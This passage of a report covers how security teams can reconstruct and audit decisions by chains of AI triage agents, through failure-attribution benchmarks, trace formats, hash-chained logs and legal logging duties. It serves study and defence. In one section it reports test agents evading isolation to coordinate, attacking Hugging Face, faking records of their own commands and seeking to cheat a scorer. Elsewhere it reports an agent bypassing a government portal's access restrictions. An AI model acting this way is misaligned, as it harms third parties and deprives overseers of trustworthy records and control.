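| 1 | Planner | the alert | "Find out whether she is travelling, then look at her laptop." |
| 2 | Calendar agent | an entry for a trip to Lisbon, dated last year | "She has a trip to Lisbon this week." |
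| 3 | Log agent | message 2 and the laptop's logs | "Large transfer, consistent with working from Lisbon." |
| 4 | Checker | messages 2 and 3, and the calendar entry | "The findings agree." |
| 5 | Reporter | all the messages | "Close. The employee is travelling." |

The login came from an intruder, so the agents should have escalated the alert. The false claim starts at step 2. The log agent builds on it, the checker lets it through, and the reporter bases the verdict on it.

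Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error through a thought experiment. Take the failed run, correct one agent's mistake, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. Several mistakes can pass this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

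t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the example, correcting the checker or the reporter would also have led to an escalation, but the calendar agent's mistake at step 2 came first, so it is the decisive error.

Someone reading the messages would struggle to find the faulty step. The sentence at step 2 looks reasonable, and no output is plainly wrong until the verdict at step 5. By then three messages rely on the claim about the trip, and a search for it returns all three. The only sign of the mistake is the year in the calendar entry.

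The definition also leaves room for judgement, because it assumes that everything after the correction goes right. Taken literally, it would make even a trivial slip at step 1 decisive, because correcting that slip would guarantee success. Annotators applying the definition had to pick out the most serious mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that seriousness can be subjective.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the faulty step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. Under this definition, a mistake isn't decisive as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. The faulty step in the example is therefore step 4, because the checker had the calendar entry and missed the year. An engineer would want to repair both agents. But if the SOC had bought them from different companies, the choice of definition would determine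 which company was at fault.

### Asking a language model to read the record

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents in the Who&When data set. The agents were answering general questions, not handling security alerts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and at first were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

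The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole record at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the record that contained the mistake (binary search). These are the averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
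|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's main figures, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the faulty agent and 14.2% in identifying the faulty step, therefore come from different methods. A model that reads the whole record can compare the agents, but it found the step less often than a random guess would. A model that read one step at a time did barely better than guessing. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

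The results were more useful in aggregate. Across the runs of one hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A team could count errors by agent this way to choose which one to improve first, but couldn't rely on the same method to explain a single dismissed alert.

Later results are higher, but they can't be compared directly with those from Who&When because the runs and the definition differ and the records are more complete. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failures of three systems, one of which is a single agent that repairs software. A language model that could look up parts of the record as needed found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%.

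### What a fuller record adds

Who&When mostly records what each agent wrote. TraceElephant also records what each agent received, along with the task, the agents' instructions and the design of the system. To find out how much this helps, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record and repeated the test:

| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
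| Without what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement. That is correct in relative terms, but the absolute increase is 13 percentage points.

In the Lisbon example, a record of outputs alone would contain five sensible messages but not the calendar entry. An investigator couldn't tell whether the calendar agent had misread the entry or the entry was wrong, or whether the checker had ever received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for the same reason, at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from the outputs.

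Early mistakes remain hard to find even in a complete record. For Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, the researchers divided the decisive steps into three groups by how early they occurred. The model found 8% of the early steps, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. The researchers suggest that an early mistake, such as dividing the task badly, often becomes visible only when later steps fail, whereas a late one tends to leave a clear contradiction close by.

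### Tracing dependencies and rerunning the chain

An investigator can narrow the search by working out which step used which information. The reporter's verdict relied on messages 2 and 3, message 3 relied on message 2, and message 2 relied on the calendar entry. If she draws an arrow for each link, she can follow the arrows back from the verdict and ignore any step they don't reach. GraphTracer, which Chen and colleagues describe among earlier methods, models the flow of information between agents as this kind of graph.

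It is hard to know which steps actually depend on which. Many agents receive the entire conversation so far, and a graph that links each step to all earlier ones can't rule out any of them. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two graph-based methods with every step linked in this way. Each found 5.5% of the faulty steps in TraceElephant, while a random choice found 8.7%. With these links, one of the methods just ranked the steps in order of time. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a graph of the actual dependencies would work.

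Replay tests a suspected cause directly. In the example, an engineer could restart the chain after step 2 with the message "No trip this week" and see whether the later agents escalate the alert. Because agents can behave differently from run to run, she should replay the chain several times with each message, the changed one and the original. If nine of ten changed runs escalate and four of ten unchanged runs do too, the message made a difference in about half of the runs.

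A successful replay shows that the message mattered, but not that it was the earliest mistake, because changing the reporter's message would also reverse the verdict. The engineer has to test earlier steps until a correction no longer helps.

Replay can also miss a faulty step. Suppose the log agent had independently overlooked the transfer. Correcting only the calendar agent or only the log agent might then leave the verdict at "close", although both were at fault. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their definition that the later steps go right, but agents in a real rerun may repeat their mistakes. When two steps are suspect, the engineer therefore also needs a run in which she corrects both.

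Chen and colleagues automated a simple form of replay. Their method picks candidate steps from the record, restarts the system at each one and checks what happens under changed conditions. This raised the average accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. The results for each system add up to only six more correct identifications across 220 failures, so part of the gain could be chance. They replayed only single steps, and more thorough experiments might do better.

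A SOC can rerun a chain only if it still has the same models and the data they read. It also has to use a recorded response in place of any action that has real effects, such as locking an account.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid much of the labelling work by planting errors in runs, because they then know where each one is. Duan and colleagues used 6,257 such failures from a collection called Who&When Pro to train RecordRoute, which finds the faulty step without a language model:

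1. RecordRoute removes the headers that identify the agent and the step.
2. It describes each step by its words, pairs of words and short strings of characters, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection.
3. In each training run, it pairs the faulty step with every other step and learns weights that give the faulty one a higher score.
4. In a new run, it scores every step and selects the highest. A second classifier then reads that step and names the kind of error.

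If two steps have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the trained model estimates the probability that step i, and not step j, is the faulty one as

1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This is the same formula as in logistic regression, applied to the difference between two steps. Anything the two steps share cancels out, which helps when later steps repeat an earlier error.

RecordRoute found the exact faulty step in 90.86% of the runs with planted errors and in 27.06% of the runs from TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally. Duan and colleagues trained it separately for each collection and tested it on runs it had not seen, so the drop doesn't come from applying a model trained on one collection to another. They also tested it on natural failures from CatchBench, which reuses part of Who&When.

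| | Who&When Pro | CatchBench | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the errors | planted | natural | natural |
| Failed runs | 6,257 | 126 | 218 |
| Average steps per run | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| Exact step found by RecordRoute | 90.9% | 37.5% | 27.1% |
| Exact step found by always choosing the last | 49.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

The comparison between planted errors and natural failures is imperfect, because TraceElephant's runs are more than four times as long as those with planted errors, and RecordRoute had far fewer natural failures to learn from. But length can't fully explain the gap, since the runs in CatchBench are nearly as short as those in Who&When Pro, and accuracy was still only 37.5%. A shortage of examples can't fully explain it either. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that Duan and colleagues tested without training it on such examples, found 62.3% of the planted errors on average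 across agent frameworks, but only 18.3% of the natural ones in CatchBench and 23.9% of those in TraceElephant.

The planted errors were probably easier to recognise. Almost half were in the last step, so a rule that always picks the last step would find almost half of them. When the researchers masked the numbers and all words that carry content, leaving punctuation, word lengths and common words such as "the", RecordRoute still found 86.75% of the faulty steps. It could apparently recognise most planted errors by the form of the text alone. Form would not reveal an error such as a misread year, because a calendar agent writes the same kind of sentence whether or not it reads the year correctly.

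In a sample of 128 planted failures, RecordRoute found the faulty step in 87.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much more capable system without that training, found it in 67.2%. This also suggests that the planted errors leave patterns a trained ranker can learn. RecordRoute may have learned how the researchers produced the examples, like the detector that recognised Heartbleed attacks by an unclosed connection. Duan and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 5.5 on natural failures, so today's best models may do better on them than the older models in these studies.

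RecordRoute also did much worse on agent frameworks that were missing from its training data. On these, it found 49.0% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the rule that always chooses the last step. A SOC would therefore need labelled failures from its own agents. Labelling 200 failures would take about 90 hours at the 27 minutes per run that Who&When required.

Planted errors are still useful for checking that a method works at all and for comparing methods with little effort. A team that wants to know how a product will perform should ask for results on natural failures, and might also ask how often the faulty step is among the product's top few choices. On CatchBench, RecordRoute's first three choices included the faulty step in 77.8% of runs, which would give an investigator a reasonable place to start.

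### When experts disagree about the cause

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. Three experts independently reviewed 289 records, marking every step they considered a cause of the failure and writing down what the agent should have done. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps. Two agreed on 27.8%, and the remaining 56.1% were each marked by a single expert.

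Some of this disagreement arises because people who agree on what happened can have different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In the Lisbon example, an analyst who thinks a SOC should always phone the employee would blame the planner at step 1 for not asking for a call, while one who considers the calendar sufficient would blame step 2.

When experts disagree about which step was faulty, a test with a single right answer marks one of them wrong. According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks therefore made language models look worse than they are. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps in each run by how many experts marked them. They then ask a language model for its answer three times, rank the steps by how often it names them, and compare the two rankings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a hand-built system and 0.79 on the shorter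 runs of automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

These scores give partial credit, so they don't contradict the low figures for finding the exact step. The experts also had more room to disagree because they could mark as many steps as they liked. Some of the steps that only one expert marked may have been marked by mistake. When Chen and colleagues asked annotators for one step per failure, the initial agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts disagree about causes, but probably less than the 56.1% suggests.

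A SOC can follow the paper's sound advice to ask several models, preferably from different companies, to identify the faulty step, and to start with the steps that most of them name. Their agreement isn't proof, because the models may make the same mistake, but the SOC can test the few steps named most often by replaying them.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The runs in these benchmarks are short. Those of TraceElephant's two multi-agent systems average 25.1 steps, with a maximum of 59, according to *ReCast* (2026). In July 2026, a failure involving about 1,200 agents left far longer records, many with millions of tokens per agent. OpenAI had been testing models on computer-security tasks, using agents it meant to keep isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI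 models and data.

OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relies on two main records:

- more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its full written reasoning

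The investigators connected these by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check whether transcripts were missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts were incomplete, and none gave times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

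Nobody could read all of this in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. This meant relying on one black box to explain others. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR could check only part of their work. They missed a large amount of data for an early version of a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case in which the agents had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

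METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the program that scored their tests worked, and less in stealing answers. Their reasoning and messages support this, as does the fact that they had already worked out how to calculate the answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated answers and passed. An investigator who knew only the real scoring rules would have struggled to understand why the agents kept going, but their written reasoning showed that they were acting on this false belief.

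However, the tests with planted hints showed that written reasoning can omit what caused a decision. METR couldn't use replay to check the main model's motives because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, which was behind about 95% of the agents. METR also noticed that its analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One analysis agent reported that another agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The report may therefore describe the agents' motives too charitably.

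The recorded actions were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had faked part of the record, so that the command shown was not the command that ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials of this kind, but its automatic search missed some known fakes, and a skilful fake might leave no trace. Benchmarks for failure attribution don't test for this because they treat the record as true. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, though METR could only guess why, so in this incident the reasoning may have been more reliable evidence than some of the recorded actions.

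METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether they would otherwise have achieved their aim.

It is also hard to name a decisive step. One agent set up the main message board, but a different board had already been in use for about five hours, so correcting that agent might only have moved the conversation elsewhere. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and METR says that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Those tasks were impossible before any agent acted, so a method that selects a step from a transcript can't identify them as the cause.

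Such a method can't find a cause in the models' training either, and the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

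## How should a chain be built and recorded so that its decisions can be reconstructed?

An investigator can reconstruct a decision only if the chain recorded what each stage received and did. Some designs make this easier than others. The October 2026 study of triage agents by Tsegai and colleagues compares six designs on the same alerts, with a full transcript of every investigation.

### What the agents' transcripts showed

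ALERT-BENCH is a test that replays recorded logs from a company network through a working SIEM, where each agent has to choose its own searches. Some earlier tests gave the agent a file of selected evidence, so they couldn't show whether it would have searched in the right place.

They first tried five common designs, all running the language model GPT-4.1:

- A single-pass agent makes up to three searches and decides.
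- A step-by-step agent uses each result to choose the next search.
- A voting design runs three investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- A self-reviewing agent criticises and revises its own decision.
- A self-questioning agent writes and answers checking questions before it settles on a verdict.

The single-pass agent missed the fewest attack alerts (40.4%) and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. The self-questioning agent missed the most (70.2%) and used more than 33,000 tokens per alert.

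The transcripts suggest this happened because the agents treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. When every search came back empty, the step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. This is only a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to judge. The habit is easy to miss in overall results because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, dismissals after empty searches were right 937 times and wrong 211 times.

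Self-review and the checking questions both spoiled far more decisions than they corrected. The checking questions corrected 25 and spoiled 132. In 74 of its 95 reversals, the self-reviewing agent had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it had already read.

A list of verdicts would not have shown any of this. The transcripts also showed whether a search found nothing or failed to run, which look the same if the software records both as "no results".

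### A chain with a shared ledger

AIDA is Tsegai and colleagues' own design, in which four agents share a ledger. It handles an alert as follows:

1. The Strategist decides what evidence it needs and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs each search. It writes in the ledger whether the search returned records, returned nothing or failed.
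3. The Strategist commits itself to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It challenges claims that the ledger doesn't support and lists evidence that is still missing.
5. The Judge decides, or orders another round and specifies what to look for. After three rounds it has to decide.

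The Judge may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack. It may dismiss only if the evidence provides a harmless explanation for the activity or the investigation was thorough enough, and a search that finds nothing doesn't justify dismissal by itself.

In one case the Strategist recommended escalating an alert about seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes, which looked scripted. The Adversary argued against this because there were no failed logins and all seven came from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert. Anyone who reads the ledger can follow this disagreement and check the logins.

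Attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts, and AIDA missed 3.1% of those attacks. It escalated more alerts than the other designs, but nearly all of the increase was justified. About 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 US cents.

To find out which agents mattered, the researchers removed some of them and repeated the test on 300 alerts, including 54 from the attack:

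| Agents with a language model | Precision | Recall | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 90.9% | 92.6% | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 85.0% | 94.4% | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 92.9% | 96.3% | 15,383 |
| All three | 98.0% | 92.6% | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full team. In the main test, the Judge overruled it 31 times, always to dismiss a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating. The debate therefore reduced false alarms, but the Strategist's proposals already had the low miss rate. The Strategist is told that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm and that an empty search doesn't prove innocence, and these instructions may explain the low miss rate better than the debate does. A team could try similar instructions on a single agent before paying to run four. Removing the Judge was the only reduction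 of the team that had a statistically clear effect.

The main test covers one scenario, and nearly all of its attack alerts came from web scanning. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from other activity. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, but the researchers didn't test the other designs on that scenario. The result also depends heavily on the language model. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, AIDA caught only five of the 54 attacks in the smaller test.

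These figures measure accuracy, and the study has no comparable figure for how well people can understand AIDA's decisions. Every version in the table kept the ledger, so the comparison doesn't show what the ledger contributes, and the researchers leave testing how analysts would use it to future work. Zhao and colleagues, who call their triage system auditable, also report mainly accuracy, speed and token use. They think a bare verdict lacks an audit trail and that the model's few written reasons provide one. But an auditor also needs a record of what the model received and did.

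AIDA's ledger comes closer to such a record, though it has gaps. The Executor shortens search results to the fields it treats as relevant, and the Strategist receives older evidence only as summaries. A ledger entry may therefore contain a detail that was missing from the Strategist's input when it proposed a verdict.

### What to record at each stage

The table lists what a trace, the ordered record of a chain's run, should include for each stage. It also shows how each item would help someone investigate the Lisbon alert, which the chain closed because its calendar agent misread a year-old entry.

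| Record | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Full input, exactly as the stage received it | Whether the calendar agent had the year or only a summary without it |
| Output | Where the claim about this week's trip first appeared |
| Model version and prompt version | Whether a recent update changed how the agent handles dates |
| Settings, such as how much randomness the software allows | How far chance could have affected the answer |
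| Retrieved evidence, with its source and time | Whether the agent misread the entry or the entry itself was wrong |
| Tool calls, with their arguments, results and errors | Whether the agent searched this week's dates, and whether the search worked |
| Permissions in force at the time | Whether the agent could open the clerk's current calendar at all |
| Human approvals | Who accepted the closure, and on what information |

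Every entry also needs a timestamp and an identifier that links it to the alert and to the previous step. METR had to estimate the times of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face incident.

For a model that returns a score, the record should include the feature values the model received. It should also include the score before any threshold is applied, so that an investigator can find near misses.

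*KYA* (2026), a design for a software layer that controls and records agents, covers much of what the table lists. It stores prompts, responses, tool calls and their results, messages in which one agent delegates work to another, human decisions, and system messages. It keeps the exact text of each database query, because a count of queries wouldn't show what the agent tried to do.

Permissions and approvals are easier to forget to record because they don't pass through the language model. In the opinion piece *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, argues that separate policy software should decide whether an agent may act, and should record the decision, the policy version and any human approval. An agent's statement that it had permission wouldn't be enough.

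Goli also wants the record to show which inputs influenced a decision. A log can prove that the agent received a calendar entry before it wrote its message, but only an experiment can show whether the entry changed the message.

### Tracing standards

If three suppliers record their agents' activity in three formats, an investigator has to translate the records before she can join them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software monitoring data, is developing one for language models and agents. In its format, a trace consists of "spans", one for each operation, such as a search or a call to a model. Each span has a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it.

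OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a span can contain. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response, which matters when a supplier uses a general name such as "gpt-4" for a series of versions. Other fields cover settings, token counts and errors.

But software using this format records instructions, inputs, outputs, tool arguments and tool results only if the team turns this on. With the default settings, the Lisbon trace would typically show five model calls and a calendar search, with the duration of each and the number of tokens used. It would not contain the calendar entry or any of the five messages, so nobody could find the misread year. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* introduces the format as a way to find out why an agent took 45 seconds to answer, and the defaults suit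 that purpose better than they suit an investigation.

Even with every option turned on, the format specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If somebody corrects the calendar after the incident, the identifier will lead the investigator to the corrected entry. A team should therefore save a copy of what the agent retrieved.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the agent's version and the prompt's name, but none for permissions or human approval. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a newsletter from a software supplier, describes this as a sign that the format serves developers more than auditors. Both need to know which version of an agent ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and under what limits. A team can add its own fields for this information, though other companies' tools won't be able to interpret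 them.

The format is also unfinished. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new records for document searches and for whole workflows. The project moved the format to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on another supplier's blog, reports that as of 21 August the format still had the status "Development" and no official release in the new repository.

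Such changes can mislead an investigator. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field that identifies the model's supplier. A search that uses only the new name will miss older records and return an empty result, and the investigator might mistake this for proof that the SOC didn't use that supplier. A team that adopts the format now should store the format's version number with every trace.

### Provenance graphs

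A trace lists steps in order, whereas a provenance graph records which step used which data. Security teams already use such graphs to investigate computers. A graph might show that an email attachment started a program, which read a password file and then opened a connection to an outside address. Tsegai and colleagues mention several detectors built on provenance graphs, such as NoDoze, which scores an alert by comparing its chain of events with past activity. They couldn't test these detectors because the logs didn't contain the causal links. A team that wants a graph has to record those links as the events happen.

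An investigator can follow the graph of the Lisbon alert backwards from the verdict to the calendar entry, or forwards. If the calendar server had returned last year's entries all morning, she could use the graph to find every other alert the chain had closed because of them.

Such links are of little use if every agent reads the whole conversation. AIDA partly avoids this problem because the Strategist's private reasoning can affect the Adversary only through the written proposal, which must cite its evidence. These citations are the Strategist's own claims and may be incomplete, but a program can check that the cited entries exist, and the Adversary can check what they contain.

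### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who controls a SOC's systems has a motive to change the records, and so might an employee or a supplier who made an expensive mistake. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a number of fixed length, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same number. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

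hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and i is the entry's position in the log. If somebody changes the calendar agent's message at step 2, its hash no longer matches the stored one. If they recalculate that hash too, it no longer matches the value used in step 3's hash, so to hide the change they would have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

*KYA* traces the idea to work by Bellare and Yee in 1997 and by Schneier and Kelsey in 1998. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) implements it in a prototype that uses only a plain text file with one event per line and a function that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. An auditor can filter the events by model, date or type, for example to list every approval to put a model into use.

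*KYA* warns that carelessly written software may convert two different values, such as a date and text that looks like that date, into the same characters before hashing them. Somebody could then swap one for the other without changing the hash.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash. He can also delete the newest entries, because the remaining hashes still match. To expose either change, the team has to store the latest hash somewhere he can't alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that runs outside the agent's computer and decides what the agent may do, suggests locked cloud storage or a public log that accepts only additions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores the hashes on a blockchain at intervals. If the interval is an hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of entries without being detected.

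*Agent Flight Recorder* criticises ordinary monitoring platforms for assuming that the log's operator is honest. That assumption may be acceptable inside one company but is harder to defend when a customer and a supplier disagree about whose agent made a mistake. An Internet-Draft proposes a common format with hash chains and optional digital signatures, but it is a working document and not yet a standard.

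A hash chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but it doesn't show that the entry was true. In the Hugging Face incident, it would have preserved the commands that agents faked. The program that carries out an action should therefore write the record, as AIDA's Executor does, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

### Why a rerun may give a different verdict

With a complete trace, an investigator can read what the agents did without running them again. A rerun instead shows what the agents tend to do with the same input, and it may not reproduce the original decision.

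Part of the reason is that the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Many suppliers let customers set a "seed", a starting number for the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry's description of the seed field, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". Results can vary even without random choices, because computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding can depend on how a busy server groups its requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice.

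In a chain, these differences accumulate. If each of five agents has a 90% chance of repeating the substance of its message, all five will do so in about 59% of reruns (0.9⁵). Tsegai and colleagues ran each design once per alert, so their figures don't measure how many verdicts would change on a second run.

If the supplier has retired the original model, a substitute with the same test results may still classify the alert under investigation differently. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on GPT-4.1 and on the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B, the two versions made the same number of each kind of error on 300 alerts but classified two of the alerts differently.

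A team can reduce the uncertainty by rerunning a single stage. For example, an engineer can run the calendar agent 50 times on the stored input, last year's entry, and count how often it overlooks the year. If it does so in 20 runs, the agent makes this mistake regularly and needs repair. If it never does, the engineer should check whether the model or its instructions have changed since the original run.

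### Storage, privacy and secrets

AIDA processes about 34,000 tokens per alert, or 136 kilobytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. A SOC with 100,000 alerts a day would store about 14 gigabytes a day, or 5 terabytes a year, and less if it stored repeated text only once. Ordinary storage would cost little compared with running AIDA on all those alerts, which would cost about $10,900 a day at the study's prices. Many monitoring services limit the size of a record, which can be a tighter constraint than the cost of storage. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace.

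Teams that monitor busy software often keep only a sample of traces, which is risky for triage. If a SOC keeps one trace in 100, it will have no trace for 99% of the attacks its agents dismiss, and nobody knows at the time which dismissals are wrong. Goli reasonably suggests recording less for low-risk agents, such as one that summarises public documents, but an agent that closes security alerts is not low-risk.

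Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The Lisbon trace contains the clerk's travel plans, the hours she works and the files on her laptop. A tool call may also contain a password or an access token, which would make the trace a target for intruders. Storing this content separately lets the team restrict who can read it, and a filter can remove known kinds of secrets before the software writes the entry.

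The clerk may also have a legal right to have her data erased, while a hash chain is supposed to show that nobody deleted anything. *aiAuthZ* allows for both by calculating the chain from the decisions and from hashes of the content, and encrypting the stored content itself. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, keeps the row and adds an entry about the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and the outcome of each decision, but can no longer read what the agent read.

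The remaining hash may still reveal the erased text if that text was short. Someone who suspects it was a city's name could hash a list of cities and look for a match. The system could prevent this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the text.

A team also has to decide how long to keep the full content. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, wasn't notified until 10 September, 12 weeks later. A SOC that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had none left to investigate by then.

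### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

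These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

Many security tools, such as a SOC's detectors, will probably fall outside the duties even then. The Act's list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and important digital networks, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but isn't binding, so a company that also uses a model to control physical equipment shouldn't rely on recital 55.

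The exclusion applies only to safety components. The Act separately lists systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A model that scores the payroll clerk's logins to find intruders is probably not such a system, but it could become one if her manager starts using the scores to judge her work.

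## What can a security team audit without seeing inside the model?

A security team that can only send a model inputs and read its outputs can check how often the model is wrong on cases with known answers, which facts change its verdicts, and whether the supplier has replaced it. The team can't rule out a failure that none of its tests triggers.

An audit is a systematic check of a model or chain against stated requirements, by someone who didn't build it. It needs a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against such a claim, for a defined part of the system and with agreed criteria. For example, "The triage agent is reliable" is too vague to check, but a team can check whether the agent dismisses fewer than 2% of the attacks in its test set, even when the firewall's logs arrive an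 hour late.

What the team can establish depends on its access:

| Access | What the team can do | What it still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Count errors on known cases, change one fact and compare verdicts, notice a new model | That no untested input makes the model fail |
| Queries with logs | Reconstruct past decisions, find the stage where an error entered, sample real dismissals | Why a model answered as it did |
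| Open weights | Keep a fixed copy, calculate gradients, study internal activity | Which training records taught the model a fault |
| Weights and training data | Trace a fault to the records behind it | That the auditors looked in the right place |

Auditors call the first level "black-box" and the third "white-box", but they use "grey-box" in two ways. Some use it to mean partial access to the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next word. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it to mean access to the prompts, logs and tool records but not the weights, which is what a company has when it runs somebody else's model. They consider this the most common position in practice, and most SOCs that buy a triage agent are probably in it.

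### Are queries enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a finite number of queries can show that a model has a failure but can't show that it has none. Suppose someone has altered a triage model to close any alert containing a certain string of 12 letters and digits. There are about 5 × 10¹⁸ such strings, so a test set would almost certainly not include the right one by chance. The paper adds that queries don't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

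mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone whose company audits algorithms, replied that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system should find out where. These audits also use all available historical data instead of invented inputs, so they show how a system treated real people.

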